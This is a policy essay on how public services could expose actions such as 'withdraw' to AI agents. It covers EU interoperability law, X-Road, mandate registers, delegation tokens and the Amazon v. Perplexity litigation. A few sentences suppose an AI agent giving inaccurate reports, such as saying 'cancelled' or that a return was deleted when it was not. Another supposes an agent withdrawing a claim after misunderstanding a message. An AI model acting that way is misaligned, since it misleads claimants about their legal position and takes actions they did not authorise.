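The European Parliament and Council's *Interoperable Europe Act* (2024) gave the European Interoperability Framework a legal basis. It created the Interoperable Europe Board, with one representative from each member state and one from the Commission. The Board develops the framework and the Commission decides whether to adopt it. Member states must take it into "utmost account" when they write their own frameworks, which is weaker than a duty to follow it. National frameworks can also be optional for public bodies, as Estonia's 2023 framework is.

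The act leaves member states free to define their public services and set the procedural rules for them, so the Board cannot use the act to order a benefit office to accept withdrawals.

The act requires an assessment before a public body sets or substantially changes a binding requirement for a cross-border digital service. The body must examine the effects on interoperability, consult the people directly affected or their representatives, and publish a report. Suppose a benefit office that serves cross-border workers plans to make everyone claim through a new portal. A claimants' group could point out during the consultation that the portal has no "withdraw" button. The office would have to listen, but could still leave the button out. An office that never builds the action sets no new requirement, so it doesn't have to carry out an assessment.

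The duty to carry out assessments began on 12 January 2025. The European Commission's *First annual report on interoperability in the Union* (2025), covering the period to July 2025, counts 32 completed assessments by the Commission and two from member states, Cyprus and Germany. The report doesn't state how many national decisions needed an assessment, so the low number doesn't prove that governments ignored the duty, but it does mean that few claimants' groups can have had a chance to use the duty.

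The act offers a more promising way to create a common list of actions. After consulting the Board, the Commission may adopt specialised frameworks for particular sectors. A framework for social benefits could define "lodge", "amend" and "withdraw" and specify what a receipt must contain. It would not be binding, but national legislators could refer to it in laws that are. The main framework is also due for revision. The Commission set up an expert group for this in May 2025 and planned to present a blueprint to the Board that December.

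### A withdrawal sent over X-Road

Estonia's X-Road is a mature system that works without a common list of actions. The software, developed by the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions, lets organisations exchange data directly and securely, without a central database of everyone's records.

State databases in Estonia must exchange data through X-Road, while private firms can choose to join, according to the Information System Authority's *Relevant National Regulation for the Execution of Trust Federation* (2017). In *Administration and reliability of X-Road*, the National Audit Office of Estonia counted 200 public authorities, 525 private institutions and 2,741 services on the network in December 2020. Members were making nearly 133 million queries a month.

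Suppose the company behind a claimant's agent has joined X-Road, and a benefit office offers withdrawals there. X-Road's *Use Case Model for Member Communication* (2025) describes the route for the older of the system's two message formats:

1. The company's system sends the request to its security server, the gateway through which members reach the network.
2. That server checks who sent the request, signs it, logs it and passes it to the benefit office's security server.
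3. The office's server checks that the requested service exists, is switched on and is open to this sender. It then verifies the signature and logs the request.
4. The office's own system processes the request and replies.
5. The office's server signs and logs the reply, and the company's server verifies and logs it before passing it on.

X-Road has detailed rules for every step except the fourth, the withdrawal itself. If the office has not built a withdrawal service, the request fails at step 3, even if the company signed it correctly.

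In the newer format, described in X-Road's *Message Protocol for REST* (2023), the organisation that provides a service chooses which standard web methods to support and what they do. These methods include GET, POST, PUT and DELETE, which are normally used to read, create, update and remove a record. A developer might match the last three to "lodge", "amend" and "withdraw", though a given service may not support all of them. In one of the protocol's examples, a pet shop's system rejects a PUT request as "not supported", and X-Road returns that error to the sender unchanged.

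DELETE is also a poor match for "withdraw". A benefit office usually needs to keep a record that someone claimed and then withdrew, but a developer who takes DELETE literally might erase that record.

An agent needs a description of a service to find out what the service supports. The protocol recommends, but does not require, a description in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing an API's operations. Estonian law was stricter and, as of 2017, required organisations to enter each data service in a national catalogue, RIHA, and keep its description up to date. A developer could therefore look up whether an office offered withdrawal, although the law did not require any office to offer it.

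Once an office has built the action, X-Road can provide strong evidence that a claimant used it. The reply contains a hash, a short code calculated from the request, which links the two messages. According to Interoperable Europe, the EU's portal for such systems, courts can use the logs as evidence. A claimant who withdrew just before the decision could therefore have the proof that Amy lacked for her VAT return. However, the logs belong to the organisations at each end, so the claimant would need a copy from one of them. An organisation can also turn off the logging of message contents, according to X-Road's *Security Architecture*.

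The benefit office decides both what its service does and who may call it. Each provider on X-Road grants access separately, so joining the network does not give a company access to everything on it. Members are supposed to set the terms in data service agreements, but the auditors found no common practice for these, and some authorities did not sign them at all. The auditors were worried about security and wanted more precise rules. The Information System Authority, which runs the Estonian network, replied that using data services could "rely solely on mutual agreements between members of X-Road". A company whose agent deals with 50 offices could therefore need 50 agreements.

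### Fetching a diploma across a border

The EU's once-only technical system (OOTS) lets public bodies in different member states exchange documents, so that people do not have to supply evidence that an authority already holds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1463* (2022) sets out how it works. The Commission's *OOTS guidance Q3 2022* (2022) includes an example with an Italian degree certificate.

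Suppose an Italian graduate applies to an authority in another member state, and the authority needs proof of her degree. The authority's portal identifies her, and a service called the evidence broker works out which Italian document meets the requirement. A directory shows which Italian body issues it. She explicitly asks the portal to fetch the diploma, looks at it in a preview space and chooses "confirm" or "cancel".

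EU law guarantees an applicant the choice of whether an authority gets her diploma through the system, a rare case in which a framework defines what a user can do. But choosing "cancel" only stops that transfer. Whether she can also withdraw her application depends on the authority's own portal and the law governing it. An AI agent that reported "cancelled" without explaining what it had cancelled could lead her to think she had withdrawn an application that was still active.

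The Commission says the system's reach is limited because EU law has not harmonised the procedures or the evidence they require, so the evidence broker has to translate between national rules. A similar broker could translate actions, letting an agent look up which Portuguese action corresponds to a German "withdraw" and what deadline applies. Member states supply the rules for the evidence broker, and they would have to do the same for actions. If a country offered no online withdrawal, its entry would be empty, which would at least make the gap visible.

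The Commission and the member states maintain the system together, drawing up detailed, non-binding technical documents by consensus. When the data models change, member states have 12 months to apply the changes to their evidence. If a catalogue of actions worked the same way, agents would need to handle both the old and new versions for up to a year.

### What "fully online" covers

The once-only system grew out of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1724* (2018), which created the Single Digital Gateway, a common entry point to information and procedures across the EU. The regulation also requires member states to offer certain procedures "fully online". Article 6 defines this in four parts:

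- Users can identify themselves, provide information and evidence, sign and submit electronically.
- They get an automatic acknowledgement, unless the result arrives immediately.
- They receive the result electronically, unless the law requires physical delivery.
- They get an electronic notice when the procedure is complete.

Article 6 does not mention correcting or withdrawing an application. A portal whose only button is "submit" could meet all four conditions.

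Withdrawing a claim is also hard to fit into the regulation's definition of a procedure, which is a sequence of actions that users "must" take to satisfy requirements or obtain a decision. Nobody has to withdraw a claim to obtain a decision on it. A government could still treat withdrawal as a procedure of its own, but the duty in Article 6 covers only the procedures listed in an annex. These include claiming a pension and reporting changes in circumstances that affect social security benefits. Someone on a benefit who finds work should therefore be able to report the job online, if her country has such a procedure, but she has no equivalent guarantee that she can withdraw a claim.

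Two other parts of the regulation would help an agent more. Under Article 10, people must be able to read about a procedure's steps, deadlines, fees and usual means of appeal before they have to identify themselves. An agent can easily check public information like this, and legislators could add "how to correct or withdraw an application" to the list without changing anyone's rights. Article 13 requires countries to let users from other member states complete a procedure online if their own residents can. Like the British open banking rule on conditional functions, this extends an existing online service to more people but does not create one where none exists.

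The regulation also does not require an API. A website that people find easy to use is enough, so the claimant's agent might have to navigate the site in a browser.

### LeiKa and GovTalk: two lists of operations

Germany has gone further than most countries in naming what public bodies do. LeiKa, its national catalogue of public services, gives each service a 14-digit key that combines an object, such as an identity card, with an operation, such as issuing, granting, extending or changing. LeiKa is part of the FIM programme, which also standardises data fields and processes.

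However, most of these verbs describe the authority's work. An agent can learn from "Identity card, issue" which service to look for in any German town, but not whether an applicant can amend or withdraw her request, because lodging and withdrawing are both steps within that service. The key also doesn't require an authority to offer an operation online. An agent could use LeiKa to find the right office but would need another list to find out what it could do there.

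FITKO, which the federal government and the states run jointly, coordinates FIM on behalf of their IT Planning Council. Federal editorial teams write and revise the entries based on federal law, and state teams handle those based on state law. This division would suit an action list, because the people who update an entry work close to the legislation. The catalogue is also widely used. When Germany set out to put its public services online, it grouped thousands of LeiKa entries into about 575 services.

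The UK government introduced the GovTalk envelope in the early 2000s as a standard wrapper for electronic documents, and both HMRC and Companies House, the company register, adopted it for filings. Senders specify an action in the envelope's "function" field. The protocol for submitting documents defines a few fixed values for this field, including "submit" and "delete".

"Delete" clears a finished exchange from the gateway after the sender has collected the reply, but HMRC keeps the tax return itself. An AI agent that took "delete" to mean withdrawing the return would wrongly tell the taxpayer that her return was gone.

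GovTalk could use the same actions for every department because they describe how messages are handled, which is the same for a tax return and a set of company accounts. A central government team defined the message envelope and each department defined the documents inside it, so HMRC can change what a tax return contains without changing the envelope. HMRC's newer Making Tax Digital APIs have their own operations, so GovTalk's shared actions cover less of the tax system than they once did.

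### GovStack's risk tiers and machine-readable descriptions

LeiKa and GovTalk were both designed before AI agents could use public services. GovStack, an international initiative that publishes specifications for digital government, wrote its *AI Readiness Guide* with agents in mind. The guide's chapter *The Governance Model* sorts automated services into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Main safeguards |
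|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational, low risk | Transit timetables, library catalogues | Encryption and basic access logs |
| 2. Transactional, medium risk | Address changes, vehicle renewals | Strong login for the person who delegates; safe handling of repeated requests |
| 3. Decision-making, high risk | Welfare grants, visa approvals, tax audits | A record of the reasoning; review by a person before the decision takes effect |

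Withdrawing a benefit claim is hard to place in a single tier. Welfare grants belong in tier 3, but a claimant who withdraws is not asking the office to decide anything, so her request is more like a change of address. Human review could even conflict with the law if a withdrawal takes effect on receipt, because the claim would no longer exist when an official reviewed it. A government that adopts the tiers should therefore apply them to each action rather than to each service. Lodging or withdrawing a claim would go in tier 2, and approving or refusing one in tier 3.

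The guide also recommends turning policies into rules that software enforces. Its example is a gateway that rejects requests to delete data until a five-year retention period has passed. That is sensible for records, but if an office had built "withdraw" as a delete operation, the same gateway would block every withdrawal for five years. The office could avoid this by having "withdraw" change the claim's status and leave the record in place.

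GovStack's *Roadmap Recommendations* proposes that governments run a central catalogue where agents would find services. The catalogue would automatically reject any service that fails its conformance tests, and contracts with software suppliers would require descriptions in OpenAPI 3.1. These descriptions would make it easy to see which actions an office offers, but an API that offers only "submit" could be accurately described and still pass. The catalogue would still be a good place to require more actions, because a government could add a test that fails any benefit service without "withdraw".

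Under the guide, an agent that is unsure what to do saves its data, opens a ticket for an official and waits, for minutes or days, until the official resolves the matter. This procedure resembles the "refer to a person" action, except that it pauses only the software and not the legal deadline.

The guide consists of recommendations and has no legal force of its own. GovStack invites feedback and additions. The guide's rules would bind a supplier only if a government wrote them into a contract, and would bind a public body only if a law or an instruction from a higher authority adopted them.

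### The case for local lists and its limits

Frameworks let each public body define its own actions mainly because each procedure rests on its own law. A single definition of "withdraw" that covered both British housing benefit and American retirement claims would be too vague to rely on. The EU has limited power over national benefits, and both of its regulations expressly leave national procedures alone. Local control also lets an office correct a mistake in its own list without waiting for 27 governments to agree.

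Missing actions cause the most trouble for people who deal with several public bodies at once. Suppose a woman who is moving abroad asks her agent to update or end her dealings with 12 bodies. If each body independently has an 80% chance of offering the action she needs, the agent can finish the whole job about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). On average, she would have to write to or telephone two or three of the bodies herself. If the chance at each body were 98%, the agent could finish the job 78% of the time. Shared formats do not change these odds, but they let the agent find out sooner which actions are missing.

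The agent's developer also has to learn what each body means by each action, test it and watch for changes. A large AI company can spread the cost of that work over millions of users. A charity that builds an agent for benefit claimants may have to limit its support to the biggest offices, which would leave out people who depend on small ones.

The legal argument supports letting each benefit keep its own deadlines and effects, but it does not justify the frameworks' letting an office refuse an electronic withdrawal that the law already allows by letter. The Single Digital Gateway regulation required electronic submission without changing who qualifies for anything. Legislators could similarly add a fifth condition to Article 6, requiring that where national law lets people correct or withdraw an application, they can do so through the online channel they used to submit it. The claimant who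 found work would then have a "withdraw" button on the website, though her agent would still need an API or a browser to withdraw the application for her.

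## Mandates, and whether a public body may refuse an authorised agent

A benefit office that builds a "withdraw" action must also decide which agents may use it, and for whom. A mandate records the claimant's permission for a particular agent to withdraw a particular claim, which a request from the agent does not show by itself. Governments already keep registers of mandates for accountants, relatives and other human representatives, and several groups are working on an equivalent for software. But even if the office accepts that the claimant authorised her agent, it might still refuse to deal with the agent.

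### The parts of a mandate

A mandate to withdraw one housing benefit claim might contain the following:

| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Whose claim is it? | The claimant |
| Delegate | Who may act for her? | The company that runs her agent |
| Scope | Which actions, on which cases? | Withdraw claim 4821 |
| Duration | When does the authority end? | After seven days |
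| Revocation | How can she end it sooner? | By cancelling it in the register |
| Record | What proves the authority and its use? | A time-stamped entry for the mandate and for each request |

A mandate's scope can only be as precise as the permissions the office offers. If the only permission is "manage claims", a claimant who wants her agent to withdraw one claim must also let it lodge others. The Agentic Legibility Stack has a similar gap, with a permission for appeals but none for withdrawals.

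Mandate rules need to specify when a revocation takes effect. Under section 13 of Book X of Germany's Social Code, which covers benefit procedures, a revocation binds the authority only when it receives notice. If an agent withdraws a claim at 10:02 and notice of the revocation arrives at 10:04, the withdrawal stands. This is fair to an office that relied on the mandate, but a claimant who no longer trusts her agent needs a way to revoke the mandate within seconds.

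### Finland's 540 mandate themes

Finland has a national register, Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, where people and companies authorise others to deal with public bodies. People use the service to act for someone else about 7 million times a month, according to Karstula's *Digitietoisku Suomi.fi-valtuudet* (2026), a presentation on a municipality's website. The service also draws on the population and company registers, so a parent or managing director can often act without a separate mandate.

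Each mandate covers a "theme", and Suomi.fi's *Mandate themes* lists 540. One theme for companies, Suomi.fi's *Procedures related to licence and supervision entities*, lets the delegate create, view and modify licence entries and start licence applications. A company can restrict the mandate to a particular entry, but it cannot use this theme to give someone view-only access.

The organisation that runs a service drafts the theme. It sends the draft to the Digital and Population Data Services Agency, where a working group proposes any corrections, according to Suomi.fi's instructions for developers. Each service then decides which themes to accept, according to Suomi.fi's *What are a person's mandate themes?* The principal chooses the delegate, the themes and the duration. The duration can be from one day to 25 years, and the default is five years.

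A Finnish principal can therefore grant less than the full list by choosing fewer themes, but cannot use the register to grant an action that no theme covers. Interoperable Europe's *Suomi.fi e-Authorizations* notes that principals can later change a mandate's scope or duration, or revoke it, and that mandates apply to a theme rather than an organisation. If another service adopts a theme, existing delegates may be able to use it too. This saves paperwork for a company with a trusted accountant, but five years of gradually widening authority would be a poor default for an AI agent.

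### Australia, the United States and European wallets

Australia's Relationship Authorisation Manager lets businesses authorise staff or others to act for them. The owner or another eligible person first links the business to a digital identity, then grants the authorisations. For the tax office, the business can grant full access or choose individual permissions, such as the separate "Lodge" and "Revise" permissions for activity statements. The tax office defines these permissions, so a business cannot create its own.

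The US tax power of attorney, Form 2848, gives the principal more freedom because parts of it are free text. The taxpayer writes in the types of tax, forms and years it covers. She can also authorise certain acts that the standard authority leaves out, and exclude others. Whatever she writes, her representative may never cash her refund cheque and may sign her return only in a few circumstances. Free text suits a taxpayer with unusual wishes, but software cannot reliably enforce a handwritten exception.

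The European Union is adding proof of representation to digital identity wallets, which are apps that hold official credentials. Its 2024 digital identity regulation requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026. Providers of electronic credentials must be able to check certain attributes against official records at the user's request, including powers to represent another person or a company. The regulation does not define these powers, so a German office could confirm through a wallet that a Portuguese accountant has a mandate but not learn whether it includes "withdraw".

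| Arrangement | Who defines the scopes? | Can the principal grant less? | Can she grant more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's register | The service's organisation, with central review | Yes, by theme and sometimes by case | No |
| Australia's register | The public body that runs the service | Yes, by permission | No |
| US Form 2848 | The tax authority, with free text from the taxpayer | Yes, by tax, year and act | Yes, within legal limits |
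| European wallets | National law and the issuer | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |

### Whether software can be the delegate

Suomi.fi's *Glossary of e-Authorizations* defines a delegate as a natural or legal person, a company or an organisation, and an AI agent is none of these. The American tax authority's form for appointing a representative is stricter, because the representative must be an individual allowed to practise before the authority. A separate form lets a company see a taxpayer's information but not act on the taxpayer's behalf.

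Software can still use a mandate that somebody else holds. An accounting firm with authority for Finland's Incomes Register can file reports directly from its payroll software, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *Granting Suomi.fi authorisation for using the Incomes Register*. The administration also has a token, a piece of signed data, that carries a company's mandate in calls to its APIs. The administration's *Puolesta asiointi Vero API -rajapinnoissa* describes a test version in which the API checks that the token is intact, still valid and issued for the right organisation. Australia issues "machine credentials" that identify a business's software, but the authority still belongs to the business.

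The company behind a claimant's AI agent could hold a mandate in the same way. Unlike software, it can sign a contract, pay compensation and answer to a regulator. But the company might refuse that responsibility, and a claimant who runs an open model on her own computer has no company to name.

Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a tool, like a browser. The claimant would log in, the agent would work in her session, and the office would treat every request as hers. This needs no new register, but the office could not tell whether she allowed the agent to withdraw the claim or only to check its progress. *When an AI Agent Acts on Behalf of a Resident*, by the identity company SpruceID, explains that logging in proves that someone controls the account, but not that the account holder approved a particular action. SpruceID sells identity systems to governments, but the problem is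 real, since an agent in her session could take any action the website offers.

### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

A delegation token lets the office check a mandate each time the agent makes a request. GovStack recommends that the token include the data owner, the delegate, the scope and a strict validity period. In GovStack's model, unlike in the Finnish definition, the delegate is the AI agent itself. For sensitive cases, GovStack also recommends secure message rooms in which the citizen, the agent and the official sign everything they send, so that nobody can later deny having sent an instruction.

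The usual technical basis is OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use another service with a person's permission. In "on-behalf-of" authorisation, the token names the agent as well as the person. A simplified token for the claimant might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "claimant-7305",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-company-12" },
  "aud": "benefit-office",
  "scope": "withdraw:claim-4821",
  "exp": 1797033600
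}
```

The fields identify the claimant, the party acting for her, the office, the permitted action and the expiry time, here the start of 12 December 2026. The process would work like this:

1. The agent asks an identity service for permission to withdraw claim 4821.
2. The service checks who the claimant is, shows her the request and asks her to approve it.
3. The service signs the token and gives it to the agent.
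4. The agent sends the token to the office with its request.
5. The office checks the signature, expiry time and scope, and whether she has revoked the permission. It then logs both names.

The office can now distinguish her own requests from her agent's. She could also allow one agent to withdraw the claim and another only to read it.

Authority is harder to verify when one agent delegates to another. If a claimant's agent may lodge and withdraw claims, and it passes the paperwork to a second agent that specialises in housing benefit, the second agent should receive no more than those two permissions, and preferably only "withdraw". *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a longer chain. The paper also points out that a credential can show which agent made a request but can't guarantee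 what the agent will do next. An agent with a valid token could still misunderstand a message and withdraw the claim.

Current practice lags well behind these designs. According to one industry figure that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which make one agent's requests look like another's.

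The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has proposed on-behalf-of flows for agents. One version sends the user an approval request through a separate channel, such as their phone. Otsuka and colleagues object that people could not keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. That is a serious problem for an agent that makes hundreds of purchases, but few people withdraw a benefit claim more than once or twice in their lives, so asking for approval each time would be reasonable.

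In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. The paper identified five areas of work but gave no implementation guidance. In the same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started a broader initiative on agent standards. SpruceID, which sent comments to NIST, wrote that no government was yet running production systems for authorising agents at scale.

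Better identification could also create a privacy problem. If every request named the claimant in full, someone could combine the logs of many public bodies into a record of her dealings with the state. SpruceID recommends selective disclosure, in which the agent proves only what the office needs to know. The agent would have to identify her to an office handling her claim, but not when asking a general question about eligibility.

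### The case for letting people choose an agent

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for online platforms. The first, delegation, is that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent she has authorised. The second, transparency, requires platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, and requires agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could have used the service anonymously, the agent need only prove that someone authorised it. The third, proportional restriction, is the test used earlier to rule out a ban on "withdraw" where a confirmation step would be enough.

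They defend delegation by arguing that the agent only exercises a right the claimant already has, so blocking the agent stops her from using that right. They accept that a platform may stop a customer from sharing her account with a friend, who might otherwise have paid for one, but they argue that an AI agent gets no such private benefit. The company that runs the agent may well benefit, though, for instance by charging a fee or collecting data. The comparison with friends is also less relevant to a benefit office, which already lets relatives and advisers act for claimants.

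Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether someone must use her account by hand or may use software. They define a delegation right as one that the user can revoke, that ties the agent's actions to her identity, and that never exceeds what she could do herself. The right does not let an agent bypass security checks or ignore traffic limits.

The economic argument is that after a company spends money adapting its agent to a platform, the platform can block the agent or demand a share of the value. A company that expects this will invest too little, even if the platform never blocks anyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that supporting one benefit office costs £40,000 and would bring in £60,000. If the company sees a 50% chance that the office will block its agent, the expected income falls to £30,000 and the company does not build the support. With these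 figures, the investment stops being worthwhile once the chance of a block exceeds one in three.

An unconditional right of access has a different drawback, because the company behind an agent does not bear all the harm the agent causes. In Zhang and Xu's model, certification is therefore the better policy in many settings. An agent that meets standards for authorisation, security, record-keeping and traffic gets protected access, and the platform can refuse any other. Their simulations use assumed values and do not estimate effects on any real platform. Certification would resemble the licensing of payment firms in open banking. It would also add costs that a large AI company could afford more easily than a charity.

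### The platforms' case for control

Amazon has made the most detailed public case for refusing agents. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its shop. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and cannot see passwords. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

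Cost is another objection. Pattison and colleagues say platforms have told them that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. They add that companies collecting training data still cause most of the automated load, and that the paper's principles would not protect those companies. When an agent orders the wrong thing, someone also has to investigate, and the customer may well call the shop first.

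Companies also have commercial reasons to control their own systems. Agents bypass the personalised product suggestions on Amazon's pages. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity has accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. A block can serve both security and profit, so it is hard for outsiders to judge the company's motive. Publishing the reason for each block, as the transparency principle requires, would at least let others check whether a milder measure would have worked.

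### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that the company's AI products had no permission to use Amazon's shop, and Perplexity declined to give the assistant's traffic a label that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

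In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. She found that an agent may break state and federal law by entering an account against the platform's wishes, even if the customer has given permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). On that view, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the platform. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

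The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

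The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They held that the assistant is a tool, so the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that they also worried Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

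The ruling does not settle whether the customer's permission is enough. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court decided who had accessed the site and did not focus on whether Perplexity had authorisation. A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives the example of LinkedIn, which could not use the hacking law to stop hiQ from copying public profiles. LinkedIn later won $500,000 and a permanent ban after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

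Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin. The judges limited the August ruling to the record before them, so it may protect Perplexity less if the trial brings out different facts about the company's servers.

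For public services, the ruling is most useful to an agent in a browser on the claimant's own computer. The court did not rule on the kind of agent that runs in a company's data centre and calls the benefit office's API directly. Such an agent should first get the office's permission, through a mandate or token that the office accepts.

### Why a public body's duties change the answer

Unlike an Amazon customer, a claimant cannot go to a competitor. A public body also gets its powers from legislation. It can set reasonable conditions for using its website, but those conditions cannot remove a claimant's legal right to claim or withdraw.

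Many countries also give people a right to a representative. In Germany, section 13 of Book X lets a claimant appoint one, whose authority covers every step in the procedure unless the mandate limits it. In the Finnish register, by contrast, a delegate can do only what the chosen themes allow. The German authority can demand written proof of the mandate. It must reject representatives who provide legal services unlawfully, and it may stop unsuitable ones from making submissions. If it rejects a representative, it must inform the claimant in writing. Pattison and colleagues want similar rules for platforms: a presumption in favour of the delegate, limited grounds for refusal and a duty to disclose any refusal.

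Legislators wrote the rules on representation for people and organisations. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a party to a federal proceeding appear with a lawyer or "other duly qualified representative", which leaves room for agencies to decide who qualifies. The Social Security Administration requires a representative who is not a lawyer to have a good character and reputation and to be able to give the claimant valuable help. An AI agent might be able to give that help, but it has no character for the agency to check.

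A representative there does not automatically have the power to withdraw a claim either, because only someone who may sign an application for the claimant can sign a withdrawal. Even an experienced lawyer may therefore need the claimant's signature. An AI agent could reasonably face the same requirement, as long as the claimant can sign electronically.

If an AI agent is merely a tool, these rules do not apply to it, since nobody needs a mandate to use a browser. A claimant who checks a completed withdrawal form and submits it herself is clearly acting in person, even if her agent filled in every field. The case for treating the agent as a tool is weaker if she told it last week to "deal with my benefits" and it decides today to withdraw a claim. An office that receives such a request has good reason to ask for a mandate or for her confirmation.

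Britain has no general statute on representation before public bodies, and regulation 31 leaves the choice of electronic channels to the Secretary of State. But the courts do not let a public body apply a policy so rigidly that it ignores exceptional cases. Public bodies must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. A disabled claimant who cannot manage the forms without an agent could argue that refusing the agent breaches this duty, which would be harder for the office to answer than a general complaint about convenience.

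A benefit office also has legal duties to pay the right person and to protect claimants' data, including medical details, from anyone without authority to see them. A false withdrawal of a claim is harder to put right than a false order from a shop. The office therefore has a stronger reason than Amazon to check an agent's authority, but a weaker reason to refuse the agent once that authority is confirmed.

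Applied to the claimant's request to withdraw, these duties suggest the following answers:

| The office's reason for refusing | Should it be enough? |
|---|---|
| The agent will not identify itself or show any authority | Yes, until it does or the claimant confirms |
| The mandate covers lodging but not withdrawing | Yes, but the office should name the missing permission |
| The agent has sent thousands of requests in an hour | Yes, for a short time, if the claimant keeps her place and date |
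| The law requires the claimant's own signature | Only until she signs |
| The agent is software | No, if the office can verify the claimant's authorisation |
| The office has its own AI assistant | No |

The office should tell the claimant directly when it refuses her agent, because the agent may not pass on the message. A 24-hour confirmation rule like the one in the rewritten regulation 8 would preserve her right to withdraw in the meantime.

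## Which institution should propose, approve, test and change the list

Adding "withdraw" to a benefit service involves six tasks, and different institutions could do each of them:

- propose the action
- fix its legal meaning, such as the deadline and who must agree to end a joint claim
- write the technical definition, including the inputs, the receipt and the errors
- test that it works
- suspend it in an emergency, or retire it for good
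- hear complaints when it is missing

Existing schemes split this work between institutions. In British open banking, a competition authority gave the order, a bank-funded body wrote the specification, and the banks built the software. In Finland, the organisation that runs a service drafts each mandate theme, and a central agency reviews the draft.

### Six candidates

The table rates the main candidate institutions on what the tasks require. The ratings summarize how such institutions usually work, and individual ones differ.

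| Candidate | Legal authority | Knowledge of the procedure | Independence from the counterparty | Speed | Funding | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Over its own service | High | None | Fast if willing | Its own budget | To ministers and courts |
| Central digital unit | Often only advisory | Moderate | Partial | Moderate | Government | To ministers |
| Minister or regulator under statute | High | Moderate, through officials | Varies | Slow | Government | To parliament and courts |
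| Independent standards body | Only what a law gives it | Moderate, with outside help | High, unless the counterparty funds it | Moderate | Fees or grants | To whoever appoints its board |
| Protocol body run by technology companies | None | Low | High | Fast for small changes | Technology companies | To its members |
| Organisation representing citizens | None | High on what goes wrong | High | Fast at spotting gaps | Donations and grants | To trustees or members |

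In Britain, the Secretary of State who can accept new ways to withdraw a Universal Credit claim also heads the department that pays the benefit, so the minister is not fully independent. A regulator outside that department would judge disputes more impartially, though few countries have one with power over benefit software.

Central digital units tend to advise public bodies rather than give them orders. Under the Australian Government's standard for agentic AI, for example, public bodies "should" select tools that suit an agent's objectives and authorised scope, give it only the access it needs and log what it does, but each body chooses the tools. The standard is for public bodies that use agents, so it doesn't give a claimant's agent the right to take any action.

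### Matching the tasks to the candidates

The allocation below is also a synthesis, and none of these institutions has put it forward.

| Task | Who leads | Who helps | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Anyone, but citizens' organisations get a guaranteed reply | AI companies, with evidence from their agents | Advisers meet the people whom a missing action harms |
| Fix the legal meaning | Minister or regulator under statute | The public body drafts | The decision changes people's rights |
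| Write the technical definition | Central digital unit | The public body explains the procedure; the protocol body maintains the format | Every office can then use the same receipts and errors |
| Test | Independent standards body | The public body supplies dummy claims | The office should not mark its own work |
| Suspend | Public body, for a few days | A regulator decides on any extension | The office sees an attack first |
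| Retire | Minister or regulator under statute | The central unit gives notice | Removing an action can make a legal right harder to use |
| Hear complaints | A regulator or ombudsman outside the department | Citizens' organisations bring cases | The office would otherwise judge its own omission |

Proposals need few restrictions because they bind nobody. An AI company may have the best evidence of what claimants ask for, but it gains when people use its agent more, so its figures need checking. A citizens' organisation has a different bias, since its advisers mostly see cases that went wrong.

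The choice of institution is closest for the technical definition. An independent standards body could write it as well as a central government unit could, and would be harder for ministers to pressure. But it would need money and staff first, and Britain is still deciding who will maintain its open banking standard. Many governments already have a central unit, which can also reuse one definition of a receipt across benefits, taxes and licences, while each public body supplies its own deadlines and legal effects.

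Citizens' organisations could also run some tests if the test scripts were published. They should not have to do all the testing, because a charity that loses a grant would have to stop.

### Who governs MCP and related protocols

MCP's maintainers control the format in which a benefit office describes its actions, but not the actions themselves.

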